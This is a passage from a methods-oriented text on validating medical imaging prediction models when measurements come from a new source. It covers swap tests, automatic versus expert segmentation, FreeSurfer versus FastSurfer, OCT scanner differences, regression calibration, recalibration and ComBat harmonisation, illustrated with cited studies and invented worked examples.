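An overall AUC can hide a loss in one subgroup. In Long and colleagues' study, the AUC fell from 0.841 to 0.684 in the 145 patients without emphysema but barely changed in the 333 with it, from 0.726 to 0.723. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives 0.742 instead of 0.841.) The study compared several subgroups, so this difference needs confirming in other patients. The emphysema entry cannot have directly caused the drop, because it came from the same records for both scores.

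To find the cause, a validator can start from the radiologists' readings and substitute the software's readings one kind at a time. The first run replaces only the diameters of the nodules that both sources found, the second replaces only their spiculation labels, and later runs do the same for nodule type, location and count. A last run adds the nodules that only the software found. The separate effects may not sum to the combined effect. For the 70-year-old, a diameter of 9.5 mm raises the risk by 3.5 points and a count of four lowers it by 1.3, but together they raise it by only 1.6. The validator can still use the runs to tell whether a program measures nodules too large or mistakes blood vessels for nodules, which are faults that need different remedies.

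## Testing image-feature models across contours, pipelines and devices

The Brock formula has few enough inputs for a validator to swap them one at a time. This is harder with an image-feature model, because a single outline, or contour, determines dozens of radiomic features at once. Researchers who have the training scans can also train a new model on the new source's measurements, which a published formula doesn't allow. Many do this and compare the new model with the old one. The comparison can show whether the new source is good enough to build a model on, but not whether a hospital can keep its present model after changing source.

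### Four tests from two sources

Call the old source A and the new one B. Training a model on each source and testing both models on each source gives four results:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | A to A: how well the present model works with the measurements it was built for | A to B: what happens if a clinic changes source and keeps the model |
| Trained on B | B to A: whether a new model would work in clinics that still use the old source | B to B: how well a new model would work if everyone changed source |

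A hospital that plans to replace its radiologists' outlines (A) with a program's (B) needs to know how a model trained on A performs on B. Comparing a model trained and tested on A with one trained and tested on B doesn't show this, because each model can learn to adjust for how its own source draws outlines.

In the invented example below, cancers are brighter than harmless nodules on source A, and the group averages are 1.2 SDs apart. Size is unrelated to either the diagnosis or the brightness. Source B draws each outline a little too far out and includes some dark lung, which matters more for small nodules, so its brightness also depends on size. With everything in SDs:

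brightness from B = brightness from A + 2 × size

A model trained on source A uses brightness alone. A model trained on source B learns to subtract 2 × size, which gives back source A's brightness exactly. The AUCs are:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Trained on B | 0.65 | 0.80 |

When the old model is applied to source B's brightness, differences in size add variation unrelated to cancer. The variance within each group rises from 1 to 5, and the AUC falls to Φ(1.2/√10), or 0.65. The new model does equally badly on source A, because it subtracts a size effect that isn't there. Comparing only the two results of 0.80 would miss this loss of 0.15.

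When the A to B result is poor, the B to B result helps show whether retraining would help. If B to B is good, source B's measurements contain the necessary information and retraining should help. If B to B is also poor, source B's measurements have probably lost some of that information, which retraining cannot recover.

All four tests need the same patients, none of them from the training set. Everything else apart from the source should also stay the same, including how the model scales its inputs. Many radiomic models use z-scores based on the training patients' mean and SD. If a validator recalculates the mean and SD from source B's values, they hide most of the difference between the sources and test a corrected model instead of the one the hospital has.

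### Experts' outlines and a network's

Three studies compared models based on experts' outlines with models based on outlines drawn by a neural network. *Radiomics Prediction of Muscle Invasion in Bladder Cancer Using Semi-Automatic Lesion Segmentation* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) predicted whether bladder tumours had grown into the muscle of the bladder wall. *Automated segmentation of the fractured vertebrae on CT* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) distinguished spinal fractures caused by cancer from benign ones. *Comparative analysis of deep learning and radiomic signatures for overall survival prediction* (Wan, Lindsay and colleagues, 2025) predicted which people with recurrent high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain tumour, would live at least a year after starting immunotherapy.

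In this table of AUCs, A is the experts' outlines and B the network's. None of the studies tested B to A.

| Test patients | A to A | A to B | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder, same hospital (31 tumours) | 0.991 | Not tested | 1.000 |
| Bladder, another hospital (55 tumours) | 0.894 | Not tested | 0.892 |
| Spine, same hospital (59 patients) | 0.87 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Spine, two other hospitals (59 patients) | 0.80 | 0.83 | Not tested |
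| Glioma, all features (154 patients) | 0.662 | Not tested | 0.471 |
| Glioma, stable features only (154 patients) | 0.700 | Not tested | 0.554 |

**Bladder cancer.** A radiologist drew a box around each tumour and the network outlined the tumour inside it. This took 35 seconds, compared with 92 for a manual outline. At the other hospital, the two models' AUCs differed by 0.002 (95% interval −0.044 to 0.048). The whole interval lies within the equivalence margin of ±0.05 that Ye and colleagues had chosen. The result from the same hospital adds little, because only four of its tumours had invaded the muscle.

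This is good evidence that a developer could build an equally accurate model from either kind of outline, but the resulting models differ. The manual model uses 24 features and the semi-automatic one uses 12, with eight in common. Their cut-offs for calling a tumour muscle-invasive are 0.574 and 0.396, so they would classify a tumour with a predicted probability of 0.5 differently.

At the other hospital, the models also disagreed on seven of the 55 tumours, six of which were muscle-invasive. The manual model misclassified 11 tumours and the semi-automatic model 10, including seven that both got wrong. Muscle-invasive cancer is usually treated by removing the bladder, so such disagreements could change a patient's care.

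The manual model might have worked fairly well with the network's outlines. Across all 1,130 features that Ye and colleagues calculated, the median ICC between values from the manual and network outlines was 0.988. They could have tested the model this way without new scans or outlines, by running it on features they already had. Even a good result would have applied only to one radiologist, who drew the boxes as well as the manual outlines that the network learned from.

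**Glioma.** Wan and colleagues made the same comparison and found a large difference. The model trained on the network's outlines did no better than guessing (95% interval 0.385 to 0.557), even though reviewers had found no significant difference in quality by eye between the network's outlines and the radiologists'. A visual check of the outlines is therefore weak evidence that a model that depends on texture will work with them.

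The low B to B result suggests that the network's outlines lost information about survival. But the training method could also easily have missed a real pattern, because the study had 2,553 features for 154 patients and only about 15 people in each of the ten test groups. The result also doesn't show what AUC the manual model would have had with the network's outlines.

That swap would probably have been riskier than in the bladder study, because only about half of the glioma features had an ICC above 0.75 between the two kinds of outline. Restricting both models to those features raised their AUCs, though the automatic model's interval still included 0.5. Wan and colleagues also trained a network to predict survival from the images without any outline. Its AUC was 0.700, the same as the best manual model's, and a change in how people outline tumours would not affect its predictions.

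**Spinal fractures.** Of the three studies, only Park and colleagues tested a swap. Their paper describes only expert outlines for the training patients, so the results belong in the A to A and A to B cells. When the network's outlines replaced the experts', the AUC fell by 0.07 at the same hospital (p = 0.044) and rose by 0.03 at the other hospitals (p = 0.37).

They call the two kinds of outline comparable. Working back from the p-values gives an average loss of about 0.02 over both test sets, with a 95% interval from a gain of roughly 0.03 to a loss of roughly 0.07, which is bigger than the margin in the bladder study. Without a B to B result, it is also unclear whether retraining would recover the loss at the first hospital.

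The overlap between outlines does not explain the results. The median Dice coefficient was 0.94 at the same hospital and 0.93 at the others, yet the AUC moved in opposite directions in the two settings. The network's errors depended on the diagnosis. At the same hospital, the typical distance between its outline and the expert's was 0.35 mm for recent benign fractures and 0.48 mm for malignant ones, probably because cancer can destroy the edge of the bone. Such differential error can raise or lower an AUC.

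Park and colleagues probably protected their model by discarding unstable features. Radiologists outlined 35 of the vertebrae again, and 175 of the 280 features were dropped because their values changed too much. The final model uses 12 of the remaining features. A model built without this filter might lose more performance when the outlines change. The filter offers only partial protection, because a feature can be stable between radiologists and still change when a network draws the outline.

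Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on fruit in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*. They trained models to tell kiwis, limes, apples and onions apart on MRI using one observer's outlines of one scan, then tested them on a second observer's outlines of that scan and both observers' outlines of a repeat scan. The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, was 0.981 with eight features that were stable across five types of MRI and 0.948 with larger sets of features that were stable within one type. However, the same 16 fruits appeared in training and testing, so a model could do well by recognising individual fruits, whereas patients in a validation study are new to the model.

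### Outlines of scans the network has already seen

A network usually outlines its own training scans more accurately than new ones, which creates a problem for B to B tests. Ye and colleagues trained their network on 129 tumours, then used its outlines of the same tumours to train the semi-automatic model. Those outlines were probably closer to the radiologist's than the network's outlines in the test sets were, so the model may have been trained on more accurate source B outlines than it was tested on.

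Wan and colleagues adjusted their network using 73 of the 154 patients, so its outlines may have followed the radiologists' more closely for those patients than for the rest. Developers can avoid this by dividing the training patients into, say, five groups and outlining the scans in each group with a network trained on the other four. Every outline then comes from a network that was not trained on that scan, as it would in a clinic.

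Validation also needs to account for failed automatic outlines. *Application of nnU-Net for Automatic Segmentation of Lung Lesions on CT Images* (Ferrante, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2022) compared manual and automatic outlines for predicting five-year survival in lung cancer. Accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and did not differ significantly between manual and automatic outlines. When the network marked several regions in a patient, the researchers kept the one that overlapped most with the manual outline. They excluded the patient if the Dice coefficient was still below 0.3.

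Ferrante and colleagues meant these steps to imitate a radiologist who rejects bad outlines. But a clinic would have no manual outline for comparison, and a radiologist judging by eye might keep different outlines. Patients whose outlines were rejected would also still need a prediction. Wan and colleagues likewise excluded five patients whose automatic outlines were unsatisfactory. As with the failed readings for the Brock score, the test should handle such scans as the clinic would.

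### The same brain scans in FreeSurfer and FastSurfer

A pipeline is the series of processing steps that turns a scan into measurements. FreeSurfer's volumes can change even between versions, and FastSurfer replaces much of FreeSurfer's pipeline with a neural network. Can, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines*, tested whether conclusions about the brain hold after this switch. They ran the same scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of ageing and dementia, through FreeSurfer 8 and FastSurfer.

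For each brain region, they separately estimated how volume was related to Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment, a memory and thinking score, and age. They adjusted the estimates for age, sex, education and head size where relevant. Each estimate gave a t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A negative value for Alzheimer's disease means the region is smaller in patients. They analysed the 68 regions in the cortex and the 64 deeper ones separately for each of the four variables, which gave eight comparisons between the pipelines.

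| Measure | Calculation | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence concordance | Rank correlation between the two pipelines' t-statistics across all regions | 0.903 |
| Support overlap | Regions in both pipelines' top 20, divided by regions in either top 20 | 0.098 |
| Direction retention | Share of FreeSurfer's supporting regions in which FastSurfer's effect has the same sign | 0.546 |

For Alzheimer's disease in the cortex, only two regions appeared in both top-20 lists, so the overlap was 2/38, or 0.053. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 68 regions would share about six.

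A correlation of 0.903 seems hard to reconcile with so little overlap. The explanation lies in how the measures treat the sign of an effect. The correlation ranks the t-statistics from most negative to most positive, while the top 20 contains the largest values of either sign. In this invented example, FastSurfer's t-statistics are all 5.5 higher than FreeSurfer's:

| Region | FreeSurfer | FastSurfer |
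|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | −1 | 4.5 |

FreeSurfer and FastSurfer put the regions in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But the two strongest effects are in regions 1 and 2 with FreeSurfer and in regions 5 and 6 with FastSurfer, so the overlap is zero. Of FreeSurfer's two strongest regions, only region 1 has an effect in the same direction with FastSurfer.

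The real results look like this kind of shift. In all four cortical comparisons, the pipelines shared fewer top regions than random lists would. For age, all of FreeSurfer's supporting cortical regions had the opposite sign with FastSurfer.

Differences between scanners could cause such a shift. Suppose Alzheimer's disease shrinks a region by 0.05 mL. Suppose also that FastSurfer gives volumes 0.2 mL larger on a 3-tesla scanner than on a 1.5-tesla one, while FreeSurfer gives the same volume on both. If 70% of the patients and 30% of the healthy people had 3-tesla scans, FastSurfer would add 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.08 mL, to the patients' average relative to the healthy group's. The patients' average would then be 0.05 mL lower than the healthy group's with FreeSurfer but 0.03 mL higher with FastSurfer. Comparing people scanned at the same field strength would give an average 0.05 mL lower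 in patients with both programs.

Can and colleagues repeated the analysis with such adjustments:

| Analysis | Evidence concordance | Support overlap | Direction retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 0.903 | 0.098 | 0.546 |
| Only scans with complete acquisition details | 0.885 | 0.194 | 0.656 |
| The same scans, adjusted for field strength and cohort | 0.892 | 0.510 | 1.000 |
| The same scans, also adjusted for site | 0.724 | 0.404 | 1.000 |

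The cohorts are successive phases of the study. Dropping the scans with missing details raised the overlap to 0.194. Both analyses used the same scans, so the further rise to 0.510, or about 13 or 14 shared regions out of 20, came from the adjustment itself. The correlation hardly changed and the directions now agreed fully, as would happen if the adjustment had removed a shift common to many regions. Can and colleagues do not establish the cause, so the scanner explanation is an inference. The site results are less reliable because having about 60 sites made the estimates unstable.

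The low overlap was also estimated imprecisely, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.6 for Alzheimer's disease in the cortex. The stability ratings also depended on the length of the lists. All eight comparisons fell into the study's least stable category with the top 20 regions, but only three did with the top five.

Can and colleagues also ran an A to B test. They turned FreeSurfer's regional effects into fixed weights, multiplied each person's FastSurfer volumes by those weights and added up the results. Across the four comparisons involving a diagnosis, this score had a median AUC of 0.561, barely better than guessing.

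They give no A to A result for these scans, so the loss caused by FastSurfer is unknown. Scores of this type can work better. Weights from FreeSurfer volumes had a median AUC of 0.718 when applied to FreeSurfer volumes from an Australian study. Weights from FreeSurfer cortical thickness had a median AUC of 0.704 when applied to thickness measured by another program, CAT12. The change to FastSurfer is therefore a plausible cause of the low AUC, but the Australian study had different patients and the CAT12 test used a different measurement.

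The 0.561 is also not an estimate of what would happen to a properly fitted dementia model, because the weights come from examining one region at a time, whereas a fitted model accounts for overlapping information between regions. Can and colleagues report the AUC only for the original analysis, which did not adjust for field strength and cohort.

### A glaucoma model on two retinal scanners

A change of device usually changes both the image and the software that measures it. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and thins the layers of nerve tissue in the retina. Doctors measure these layers with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that uses light, and each manufacturer's software identifies them differently.

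Mohammadzadeh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Prognostic Model for Prediction of Functional Glaucoma Progression*, trained a network to predict which eyes would lose more of their visual field. The network combines clinical information, a photograph of the optic disc and OCT thicknesses from a Cirrus scanner. The AUC was 0.839 in test patients scanned on the Cirrus and 0.754 in a separate group scanned on a Spectralis, made by another company. The Spectralis group had 248 eyes from 158 patients according to the methods section, but 291 eyes according to the abstract.

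These look like A to A and A to B results, but no patient was in both groups. Several findings suggest that the second group was harder to predict for reasons other than the scanner:

- Two glaucoma specialists made predictions from the same kinds of information. Their AUCs fell from 0.629 and 0.680 in the first group to 0.438 and 0.531 in the second, a larger drop than the network's.
- All versions of the network did somewhat worse in the second group. They included one with only clinical information and one that added the photograph, and neither used OCT.

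The specialists also saw the OCT thicknesses, so the new scanner may have affected the specialists too. The scanner could not have affected the versions without OCT, so they are better evidence that the patients differed.

The Spectralis measurements had another complication. The network expects thicknesses from the areas that the Cirrus reports, so Mohammadzadeh and colleagues rebuilt these areas from the Spectralis data:

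| Measurement | Cirrus | Spectralis, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve fibre layer around the optic disc | 12 sectors, like the hours on a clock | 768 points on a circle, grouped into 12 sectors |
| Area measured in the macula, the central retina | An ellipse of 4.8 × 4.0 mm without its centre | The central 36 squares of a grid |
| Parts of the macula | Six wedges | Upper half, lower half and four quadrants |

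The match is only approximate because the Cirrus wedges do not overlap, while the upper half of the Spectralis grid contains both upper quadrants. The AUC of 0.754 therefore reflects both the Spectralis and this particular conversion, and another conversion might give a higher or lower value.

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues conclude that the model generalises to the other device, partly because the fall in AUC was not statistically significant (p = 0.122). The 95% interval for the fall, calculated from that p-value, is about −0.02 to 0.19, so the results are compatible with no loss and with a loss that would make the model much less useful.

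Scanning the same eyes on both devices within a short time would remove differences between patients. Running one layer-finding program on both sets of images, if it can read them, would separate the effect of the images from the effect of the manufacturer's software. If a validator has only separate groups of patients, the versions of the model without OCT can serve as a rough control. If their AUC falls by 0.05 between the groups and the full model's falls by 0.085, differences between the patients probably account for much of the loss.

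## Choosing a correction when two sources disagree

If a model gives wrong risks when it uses measurements from a new source, a hospital can correct the measurements, the model or both. These options need different data and fail in different ways.

| Option | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Require the original source | The same tool, version and settings, or the same raters | The maker withdraws the version, or the raters leave |
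| Convert the new measurement | Scans measured by both sources, but no diagnoses | Random error remains, and the best conversion depends on the patients |
| Recalibrate the model | New measurements and diagnoses for enough patients | Differences between patients get mixed up with the measurement difference |
| Retrain on several sources | Training scans measured by every source | The next source may differ from all of them |
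| Keep only features with a high ICC | Repeated outlines of some scans, and a refitted model | Useful features are lost |
| Harmonise statistically | A group of patients from each source, with no paired scans | A sicker group looks like a source that measures differently |

Sometimes a correction is not worth the effort. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* considers using a model of six-year diabetes risk, developed with measured body mass index (BMI), in clinics that would rely on self-reported weight and height. Larger differences between measured and self-reported BMI made calibration worse but hardly affected the AUC. The average predicted risk was only about 1%, so overestimating it would be unlikely to change decisions. The paper concludes that a new study to update the BMI coefficient would probably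 not be worthwhile.

### Keeping the original source

A hospital can install an old version of a program in a container, but this option isn't available when a radiologist made the original measurements. Even with the same program, measurements may differ if the scanner has changed. *Do different spectral domain OCT hardwares measure the same?* compared two retinal scanners in 37 patients. With each maker's own software, the average thickness of the central area of the retina was 270 µm on the Cirrus and 284 µm on the Spectralis. When the researchers ran one independent program on both devices' images, the average thickness at the very centre was 226 µm and 229 µm, respectively.

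The shared program seems to have removed most of the offset, though the two comparisons used slightly different measurements. The devices were still not interchangeable, because the correlation between them was 0.85, which implies that the difference between their measurements varied from patient to patient with an SD of about 10 µm.

### Converting a reading by inversion or regression

Suppose an agreement study of lung nodules gives this relationship between a new tool's reading W and the developers' reading X, in millimetres:

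W = 2 + 1.1 × X + random error with an SD of 1

In the study's patients, X has a mean of 10 and an SD of 3, and its own random error is small enough to ignore. The new tool reads 19 mm for one patient. Inversion solves the equation for X and leaves out the error:

X = (19 − 2) / 1.1 = 15.5 mm

Regression instead estimates the average X among patients for whom the new tool reads 19 mm. The mean of W is 2 + 1.1 × 10, or 13, and its variance is 1.1² × 9 + 1, or 11.89:

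X = 10 + (1.1 × 9 / 11.89) × (19 − 13) = 15.0 mm

The results differ because nodules near 10 mm are more common than very large ones, so a reading of 19 mm is more often too high than too low. Regression allows for this by moving the estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the tool is noisier. With an error SD of 3 mm, regression would give 13.0 mm, while inversion would still give 15.5 mm.

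In the invented model for the six nodule patients, the odds of cancer are even at 14 mm and double every 2 mm. The unconverted reading gives a risk of 85%, inversion gives 62% and regression gives 59%. Most of the correction comes from removing the offset and scale. The regression figure is closer to the share of such patients who have cancer, because a risk model has to be right on average for everyone with a given reading.

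Regression depends on which sizes are common, so the same reading converts differently in different clinics:

| Clinic | Mean of X | SD of X | 19 mm by inversion | 19 mm by regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening clinic | 6 mm | 2 mm | 15.5 mm | 13.8 mm |
| Agreement study | 10 mm | 3 mm | 15.5 mm | 15.0 mm |
| Cancer centre | 15 mm | 5 mm | 15.5 mm | 15.4 mm |

A screening clinic that copied the agreement study's regression equation would therefore overestimate the size of this nodule by more than a millimetre. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design*, offer a solution. They work on measurement error in studies of diet, where a questionnaire stands in for a more accurate measurement. The equation for the new reading given the old one describes how the tool behaves, so it may hold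 in another population. The equation for the old reading given the new one also depends on who the patients are. They take the offset, scale and error variance from the agreement study and everything else from the new population. With one input, their result becomes:

share kept = 1 − error variance / variance of W

X = (mean of W − offset) / scale + share kept × (reading − mean of W) / scale

At the screening clinic, W has a mean of 8.6 and a variance of 5.84, so the share kept is 0.83 and the reading converts to 13.8 mm. The clinic can calculate this from the new tool's readings alone, but it has to assume that the tool's offset, scale and error are the same in its patients. That may be false if, for example, the tool is less accurate on nodules that touch a vessel.

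### When a conversion is not enough

A conversion can remove a large average difference and still leave poor agreement. *HippoMamba* (2026) compares a new network's hippocampal volumes with FreeSurfer's on 600 scans from 150 people. The network's volumes were about 27% smaller across the range of sizes, so dividing them by 0.73 would remove most of the average difference. This could raise the absolute-agreement ICC from 0.24 to about 0.77, which was the ICC for consistency. It could not raise it much further, because the correlation between the two sources was 0.78, which no straight-line conversion can improve.

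Dividing every volume by the same number would not help a model that uses the rate of shrinkage either, because it leaves percentage changes the same. In people followed for at least two years, the network measured an average loss of 2.05% a year and FreeSurfer measured 0.99%. Retinal scanners have a similar problem. *Retinal Nerve Fiber Layer Rates of Change* reports that this layer thinned significantly faster on the Spectralis than on the Cirrus in some sectors around the optic disc. A conversion fitted to single visits may therefore be wrong for a model that compares visits.

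Different parts of an organ may need different equations. *Standardized conversion model for retinal thickness measurements* compares the Cirrus with another scanner, the Triton. The scanners place the outer boundary of the retina at different layers and measure the nerve fibre layer on circles of slightly different sizes. The ICC ranged from 0.45 for one sector of the nerve fibre layer to 0.91 for part of the macula.

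A regression conversion also assumes that the new measurement adds no information about the disease beyond what the old one contains. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* shows how large the error can be when this assumption fails. The study used waist circumference in place of visceral fat, the fat around the internal organs, to estimate a link with insulin resistance. The reference estimate was 27%. Waist circumference gave 30% without correction and 67% after standard regression calibration, even though the people measured both ways were a random sample of the same study. A likely reason is that waist circumference also reflects other fat that affects insulin resistance, while standard calibration treats its whole effect as that of visceral fat.

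### Recalibrating the model

A hospital with diagnoses for its own patients can adjust the model instead of the measurements. De Jong and colleagues list four updates, from smallest to largest: changing the intercept, multiplying all the coefficients by one number, re-estimating each coefficient, and adding new inputs.

In a model with one input, changing the intercept and multiplying the coefficient can do the same job as a regression conversion. For the nodule model and the new tool above, the update is:

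new log-odds = −1.098 + 0.833 × old log-odds

The unconverted reading of 19 mm gives old log-odds of 1.73, which the correction changes to 0.35, or a risk of 59%. In practice, the hospital would estimate the two numbers from its patients' diagnoses. The usual minimum of 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group is a sensible guide here.

With several inputs, the two methods can give different results. In the earlier Mayo example, a program that read every diameter 20% too large reversed which of two patients had the higher predicted risk. Adjusting the intercept and multiplying all the coefficients by one number cannot restore the order, because this applies the same linear change to both patients' log-odds. It would also weaken the effects of age and smoking, which the program did not measure. Dividing the diameters by 1.2 restores the original risks.

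Recalibration also corrects for other local differences, such as how common the disease is. This makes it hard to reuse, because the new intercept combines the effects of the tool and the patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a breast cancer mortality model tested in eight countries, where the calibration slope in a new country was expected to fall between 0.41 and 1.58. An adjustment that works in one hospital may therefore make predictions worse in the next, even if both use the same software.

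### Keeping only features with a high ICC

Developers of image-feature models often have several people outline the same scans, calculate each feature's ICC and discard features below a cut-off such as 0.75 or 0.90. They have to do this before fitting the model, because removing a feature from a finished model leaves the other coefficients wrong. In the glioma study, such a filter raised the AUC for both manual and automatic outlines.

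If only one rater is available, a program can alter that rater's outlines to imitate others. *Developing Predictive and Robust Radiomics Models for Chemotherapy Response* (2026) did this with small random changes to outlines of ovarian tumours, and used only the training patients to calculate the ICCs. Random changes imitate random variation between readers better than a reader's consistent bias, so a feature may pass this filter and still shift when a new radiologist draws every outline slightly too large.

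The filter can also discard features that predict well. In *Segmentation variability and radiomics stability for predicting Triple-Negative Breast Cancer subtype*, Cama, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) studied MRI scans of 244 patients, 71 of whom had triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive type. They altered each manual outline in four ways, from a slight enlargement to a crude ellipsoid whose overlap with the original averaged only 0.40. They trained separate models on 1,130 features from each of the five kinds of outline.

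Four features were among the most useful for all five kinds, but two of them would have failed an ICC cut-off of 0.90. Cama and colleagues point out that a feature can have a low ICC and still correlate strongly between outlines, because the form of ICC they used penalises an offset. The consistency ICC is therefore the better filter if a conversion can remove the offset.

The AUC was 0.673 with the manual outlines and 0.671 with the ellipsoids, which suggests that precise outlines added little. But both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the features that ranked highly most often across 130 random splits of the data. Data from the test patients in any one split had therefore influenced the choice of features through other splits. Models whose features were chosen within each split had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58. The researchers also tested each model only on the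 kind of outline used to train it.

### How ComBat adjusts for the source

ComBat is a statistical method that geneticists developed to combine laboratory batches, and imaging researchers now use it to combine scanners and hospitals. It needs no paired scans. For each feature, it assumes:

measurement = α + β × covariates + γ + δ × random error

The overall average α and the effects β of covariates such as age and sex are the same for every source. Each source has its own shift γ and its own spread δ. The calculation takes four steps:

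1. Estimate α and β from all the sources together.
2. Subtract each patient's expected value, α + β × covariates, and divide by the pooled SD, σ. Call the result z.
3. Estimate γ and δ for each source from the mean and spread of its z values.
4. Calculate the adjusted measurement: α + β × covariates + σ × (z − γ) / δ.

With few patients, the estimates in step 3 are unreliable for any single feature, so ComBat pools information across features. It pulls each shift towards μ, the source's average shift over all its features:

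pooled γ = (n × τ² × raw γ + δ² × μ) / (n × τ² + δ²)

Here n is the number of patients from that source and τ² is the variance of the source's shifts across features. Suppose one feature has a raw shift of 0.8, μ is 0.2, τ² is 0.05 and δ is 1. With 10 patients the pooled shift is 0.4, and with 100 it is 0.7. ComBat estimates the spread in a similar way.

ComBat assumes that age has the same effect on measurements from every source. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, point out that this assumption fails when a source multiplies the whole measurement, because it also multiplies the effect of age. In their tests on MRI measurements of the brain's wiring, the adjustment remained adequate when one source's age effect was 0.8 times the other's but failed badly at 1.8 times. A program that reads 10% high multiplies the age effect by only 1.1, so it should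 cause little trouble of this kind.

The number of patients ComBat needs depends on the goal of the correction. Jodoin and colleagues obtained reasonable alignment with 16 to 32 people from the new site, preferably with ages spanning at least 40 years. In *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the adjusted data still showed the correct relationship with age. This required more than 162 people across two sites, with average ages less than four years apart.

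### How ComBat can remove signs of disease

A difference in health between two groups of patients can look exactly like a shift between sources. In the invented example below, two programs measure the hippocampus identically, but most of source B's patients have Alzheimer's disease, and ComBat is not given the diagnoses. For simplicity, the example leaves out ComBat's pooling and its adjustment for spread.

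| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 80, averaging 7.5 mL | 20, averaging 7.5 mL |
| People with Alzheimer's disease | 20, averaging 6.0 mL | 80, averaging 6.0 mL |
| Average of everyone | 7.2 mL | 6.3 mL |
| ComBat's adjustment | −0.45 mL | +0.45 mL |
| Healthy people afterwards | 7.05 mL | 7.95 mL |
| People with Alzheimer's disease afterwards | 5.55 mL | 6.45 mL |

Across both sources, the gap between healthy people and patients shrinks from 1.5 mL to 0.96 mL. A dementia model would now underestimate the risk for source B's patients, although their measurements were correct.

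*TRAECR* (2025), which describes software for preparing brain scans for analysis, recommends including the diagnosis as a covariate when it differs between sites. In the example, ComBat would then leave the volumes unchanged, because healthy people average 7.5 mL on both sources. This can work for research that compares groups of people whose diagnoses are known, but a diagnostic model has to work before anyone knows the diagnosis.

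Including the diagnosis in the correction can also reveal it to the model being tested in a validation study. Suppose the expected value is 10 for healthy people and 12 for patients, and a source has no shift but twice the usual spread. If a healthy person and a patient both have a reading of 12, the correction changes the healthy person's reading to 10 + (12 − 10)/2, or 11, and leaves the patient's at 12. The readings were identical, so the new difference comes entirely from the diagnosis. With hundreds of features, a model can learn to recognise this difference.

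Jodoin and colleagues recommend estimating the adjustment from healthy people only and then applying it to everyone. They tested this at one site with 100 healthy people, 28 with mild cognitive impairment and 24 with Alzheimer's disease. The patients' values remained visibly abnormal after the adjustment, but moved into the normal range when the researchers estimated it from all 152 people. The healthy-only method suits diagnosis because it can adjust a new patient's values before the diagnosis is known, but it would miss errors that a program makes only in shrunken brains.

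Harmonising patients and healthy people separately does not solve the problem, because a clinic would have to know which group a new patient belonged to before it could adjust the scan. *Accelerated grey matter degeneration in relapsing remitting multiple sclerosis* used ComBat this way on brain volumes, partly to correct for a change between FreeSurfer 6.0.0 and 7.1.1. In that study, each version had processed a different group of patients, so ComBat could not distinguish the effect of the version from differences between those groups. Newer variants of ComBat try to separate such causes. *Category-ComBat with distribution coefficient* argues that the standard model does not distinguish biological covariates from imaging factors such as the scanner, and may therefore remove real biological differences.

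### Standardising by cohort in the aneurysm study

Roa Castro and colleagues used a simpler adjustment for aneurysm growth. They subtracted the cohort's average surface movement from each patient's and divided the result by the cohort's standard deviation. One cohort was the 42 aneurysms that the junior and senior raters measured, and the other was 19 aneurysms from a public dataset made with a different type of MRI. In millimetres, the model gave a 50% probability of growth at a smaller movement in the public dataset. On the standardised scale, the two cohorts' estimates of this threshold largely overlapped.

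They take this overlap as a sign that standardisation corrects for differences between scanners and protocols. The evidence is weak, because both cohorts were small and the model started from the same assumption about the standardised cut-off in each.

They did not use this adjustment when they tested transfer between cohorts. Instead, they kept the mean and SD of the cohort each model was trained on. The model trained on the public dataset had an AUC of 0.86 against the senior rater's labels, the same as the model trained on those labels, but its kappa was 0.39 instead of 0.66. A cut-off in the wrong place would produce this pattern. Standardising with the new cohort's mean and SD might have helped, but they report no result for that.

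Setting a separate cut-off for each cohort from its own average and SD could also have done harm. For example, if movement in one cohort averages 0.05 mm with an SD of 0.10 mm, a cut-off one SD above the average is 0.15 mm. If a second clinic has the same SD but sees more growing aneurysms and averages 0.15 mm, its cut-off is 0.25 mm. An aneurysm that moved 0.20 mm would then count as growing in the first cohort and stable in the second.

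Roa Castro and colleagues state that the method assumes a new cohort's sources of variation are similar to those in the training data. If image quality, outlining or alignment differs greatly, they suggest re-estimating the mean, SD and measurement error from a small local set. The model also compares the aneurysm with the healthy vessel, which can remove an error that affects the whole scan. This comparison assumes that the healthy vessel has not changed and that errors affect it and the aneurysm equally, although the researchers note that some scans lose more signal inside aneurysms.

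### Three corrections in one liver study

Starmans, Buisman and colleagues (2021), in *Distinguishing pure histopathological growth patterns of colorectal liver metastases on CT*, tried multi-rater training, ICC filtering and ComBat on the same patients. Bowel cancer that has spread to the liver grows in different patterns, which affect survival, but doctors can identify them only under a microscope after surgery. The researchers tried to distinguish two of these patterns on CT in 93 lesions (46 of one type and 47 of the other) from 76 patients.

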